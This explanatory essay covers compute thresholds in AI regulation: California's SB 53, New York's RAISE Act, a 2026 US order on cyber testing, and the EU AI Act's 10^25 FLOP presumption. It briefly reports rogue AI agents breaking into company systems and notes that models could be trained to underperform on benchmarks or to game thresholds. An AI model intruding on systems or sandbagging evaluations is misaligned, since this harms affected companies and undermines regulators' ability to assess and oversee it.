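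A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model with the intention of using that much compute. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must now publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. The main one, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill set no standard for the framework's content and required a company only to explain whether and how it managed the risks.

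New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and to some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since followed, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

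SB 53 has a review clause that serves the same purpose as the Biden order's interim provision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can predict whether they will cross a compute threshold because they plan their runs in advance, but outsiders can seldom estimate compute precisely enough to show that a particular company has crossed 10^26 operations. The department must also align its definition with any federal one, as far as the law's purposes allow.

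Newsom has meanwhile proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, includes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency. If California applied the baseline standards to every AI company, the compute threshold would matter less, because companies below it would also have duties.

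### A federal test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process by 1 August to determine whether a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" based on its cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order itself does not define the term.

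A classified test of hacking skills avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, since a model with strong skills would qualify however little compute its training took. But agencies can only test a model that exists, whereas the Biden order also covered training that companies were still planning. The order covered biological weapons as well as hacking. Outsiders would also find a classified test even harder to check than a compute figure.

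Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the framework in early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had still not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models the framework covers, and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description may be closer to practice than "voluntary", since the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

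### What Anthropic's disclosure does to the threshold

Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. This raises a practical problem for California, because some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan said this in an article about a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

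According to backslashN, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could then release one of them without the transparency report that the law requires for frontier models, though it may well publish one anyway. The company itself probably remains covered, because a single run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that the Mythos and Fable models had probably exceeded 10^26 operations, while several versions of the mid-sized Opus had used fewer.

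He also suspected that part of Opus 4.8's strength came from distillation from Mythos. If so, a model below the threshold could gain abilities from one above it. New York's original bill was meant to close that gap, but California's definition does not mention distillation.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the Claude models' compute had typically been too high. An outsider relying on such estimates would tend to wrongly place models above the threshold. If Nesov's revised figure of about 7.5 × 10^25 is right, he originally did this with the first Opus 4 models.

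According to backslashN, the disclosure was bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because trailing developers might soon need too little compute for monitors to notice. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If we guess that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it, which is almost exactly the reporting threshold. The next improvement in methods would then let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold. The California Department of Technology's first recommendations on whether to change the number are due four weeks after Kaplan's article.

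## The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP

Ten days before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, their draft contained the same threshold as the US order, 10^26 FLOP. In the last round of talks they lowered it to 10^25, which GPT-4's training compute had probably exceeded.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament negotiates the final text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems according to their use and asked little of companies that only supplied the underlying model. In December 2022, the Council proposed extending some of the rules to general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses, but left the details for later. This was within days of ChatGPT's launch, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis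 of the deal on the Act. In June 2023, Parliament went much further. It wanted every developer of a "foundation model", large or small, to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register the model in an EU database.

Neither position set a compute threshold. According to Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, critics thought Parliament's rules were too heavy for small developers, and in October Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a separate category for "very capable" foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support the Presidency's approach. They wanted codes of conduct instead. *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported that France and Germany feared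 for the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

On 28 November the Presidency sent member states a compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The two main ways a model could fall under the stricter rules were to take more than 10^26 FLOP to train or to reach 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The FLOP threshold very likely came from the US order, which Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The draft also repeated the order's odd definition of a floating-point operation.

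The final talks began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, the day Google announced Gemini, and ran for 22 hours before a break. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in that session. On 7 December the news site Euractiv described a compromise text that automatically classed models above 10^25 FLOP as "systemic", in a passage quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The figure of 10,000 business users remained only as one factor for the Commission to weigh. The negotiators reached the full deal on 8 December.

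The published texts do not explain why the threshold was lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but the reason may lie in the draft's definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. With a threshold of 10^26, even the most advanced model of the day would not have been presumed to have them. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 fixed that. The change would also have suited Parliament, whose approach seemed to have prevailed, according to Agence Europe.

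Protecting European companies is a less convincing explanation for the choice of 10^25. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) listed six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, none of them European. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would therefore have been below a threshold of 10^24 too, at least at first, though the higher threshold gave them more room to grow.

### Whether compute estimates shaped the number

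The EU's choice of threshold depended more on a good estimate of GPT-4's training compute than the American choice did. The American threshold was far above any plausible estimate, while Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is only about twice the EU threshold. If the negotiators meant to include GPT-4, they must have relied on a figure from Epoch, the July leak or OpenAI.

Epoch's figures certainly reached the debate. Guillem Bas, of the policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, wrote recommendations for the negotiators that October. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, proposed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and cited Epoch for the claim that only seven models exceeded it. His follow-up note, which he wrote after the US order, has a table of Epoch's estimates with GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25. Bas treats the negotiations as still open, so Epoch must have had its present estimate for GPT-4 before the deal.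 (He dates one count of models to September 2024, presumably a slip for 2023.)

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also drew on Epoch's data. Shortly before the final talks, it reported that people were debating thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. It counted no models above 10^26, two between 10^25 and 10^26, and eight between 10^24 and 10^25. One of the two was from OpenAI and the other, which it marked as unconfirmed, was from Inflection. It gave GPT-4's compute as 2.1 × 10^25 in one table and 2.15 × 10^25, the leaked total, in another, so it may have used both Epoch's data and the leak.

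Both organisations wanted strict duties to start at 10^24 FLOP, not 10^25, and Bas preferred to keep any number out of the law so that the Commission could update it easily. If their papers influenced the outcome, it was probably through their counts of models. A negotiator who wanted the stricter rules to cover the leading model and little else could have taken 10^25 from The Future Society's table.

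At a press briefing on the Monday after the deal, the Commission said the criterion was meant to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. The negotiators had apparently not discussed whether existing models met it. The Commission added that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind. This denial is some evidence that the negotiators didn't fit the number to GPT-4, but officials have good reason to avoid saying that they aimed a law at one company. Two days earlier, Deutsch's report had cited experts who thought GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify.

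Later official documents don't show what the negotiators used to set the threshold in 2023. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It cites Epoch for the estimate that training a model at that level costs tens of millions of euros, but the Epoch study dates from 2024.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says only that the threshold was "likely established" to capture models as capable as the best of the time. It does not claim that the negotiators took the number from Epoch's work. Jaime Sevilla, a co-author of the study and co-founder of Epoch, would have been well placed to know if they had.

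Epoch has a stronger claim to the general idea of regulating models by compute. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits governance researchers with this suggestion and refers in a footnote to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, the paper on which Epoch built its database. It also mentions the example of 10^26 FLOP in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that may have influenced the US order. Epoch's work was therefore part of the background to the negotiations, and its estimate for GPT-4 was available in time, but its influence on the choice of 10^25 is only presumed.

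### What happens above 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, this total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

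Counting compute beyond pre-training can put a model over the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for training after the main run. A model with the same split and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would total about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Synthetic data is harder to account for, because a developer may generate far more text than it keeps and not know how much compute went into the part it used.

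Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually learn before then, since companies reserve chips for a large run well ahead. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows that the model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins.

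The provider can contest the presumption in its notification, for example by arguing that the model is less capable than its compute suggests or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to Commission guidance. A provider therefore cannot safely ignore them while it waits, even if it expects to win.

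The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission needs only a delegated act to change the threshold, which Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. The Presidency's November draft would have used a procedure that gives member states more say.

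Article 55 additionally requires providers to test their models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. Providers of open-source models lose the exemptions they would otherwise have. These requirements go considerably further than the US order, which required reports at ten times the compute.

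The Future Society estimated the cost of such duties, using Parliament's stricter version, at about €1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP, or 0.42 per cent of a €234 million investment. The percentage is low partly because the investment includes buying all the chips. The same €1 million would be a few per cent of the cost of a training run in the tens of millions of euros, which is still modest.

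A lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025. These treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models that meet these criteria may not qualify and some that don't meet them may. The Commission had first proposed 10^22 and raised it after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

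A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Hardly any modification of the largest models will meet this condition. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modification would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the systemic-risk threshold for training a new model.

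### Compute as a proxy for risk

The first prominent objection was that the threshold was too high. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. He argued that models at 10^24, such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that the EU should not leave to self-regulation, and he wanted the Commission to lower the threshold by delegated act. His count of models came from The Future Society, as did his estimate that compliance would cost about 1 per cent of the investment at 10^24.

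By mid-2025, AI companies were instead asking the EU to raise the threshold, which they called too blunt, because it covered more and more models. Erben and colleagues also recommended a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. They thought a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 would include older ones that probably posed no systemic risk.

These complaints are compatible if the threshold is meant to keep pace with the largest training runs. One option that Erben and colleagues discuss is a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. That would have been about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the autumn of 2023, when GPT-4 was the largest, and about 4.6 × 10^25 after Grok-3 came out in February 2025. By this measure, 10^25 was too high when Hacker wrote and too low by the time the companies complained.

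Another objection is that compute is the wrong measure, wherever the threshold is set. Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues that it predicts risk poorly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that developers may game a threshold instead of dealing with risks, and that regulators may concentrate on large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones. Cohere sells models and so has an interest in the outcome, but supporters of thresholds accept part of its argument. Erben and colleagues expect any definition of cumulative compute to encourage designs that comply on paper while defeating its purpose. Cohere also claims that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, which fits the American threshold better than the European one.

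In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look from regulators. (Heim also worked on the later study for the Joint Research Centre.) As with the US order, the main advantage is that a developer can apply the test before training. The paper concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that better algorithms weaken the link over time. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also called compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now.

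The filter argument works better for harmless models that the threshold catches than for dangerous models that it misses. The provider of a harmless model has a strong incentive to point out the error, and the law provides a procedure for doing so. The provider of a dangerous model has no such incentive, so the Commission must notice the model and designate it. The EU's threshold is also more than a filter, because the duty to reduce risks applies as soon as a model crosses it. A provider that finds little risk should have little to reduce, but it must still do the testing and paperwork.

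### A growing number of models

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from a handful in 2023 to 33 in Epoch's mid-2025 count. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to project the number at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to 2,007. The upper figure seems implausible, but even a hundred models would be a lot for an office that is supposed to examine the risks of each one.

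Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would solve that problem, but the Commission would then have had to individually designate the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute, even though the presumption is meant to catch such models. When Erben and colleagues made their recommendation in 2025, they believed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency, but they called the evidence on efficiency highly uncertain.

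Testing capabilities directly would avoid the dilemma, and recital 111 already provides for benchmarks to supplement compute. After the 2023 deal, the Joint Research Centre began an internal study of the rules for general-purpose models and concluded that more scientific work was needed. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six reports. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and others deal with safety benchmarks and a model's reach. The reports give the experts' views and do not bind the Commission.

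In his 2023 note, Bas advised against using benchmarks for the time being, because models soon reach top scores on them and a developer could deliberately train its model to do badly. Test results also come too late for a notice that is due before training ends. Tests seem better suited to deciding contested cases, or to finding models below the threshold, than to replacing compute altogether.

The Commission has been considering changing the threshold since at least 2025. After DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with little compute, the law firm Pinsent Masons described pressure both to raise and to lower it. Raising it would fit the EU's drive to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would recognise that capable models were getting cheaper to train. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and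 Germany wanted it raised and that the Commission planned to brief member states that September. The Commission's guidance still gave 10^25 FLOP in April 2026, and the threshold does not appear to have changed by December.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline applies to any 2023 model still on sale there, including GPT-4.
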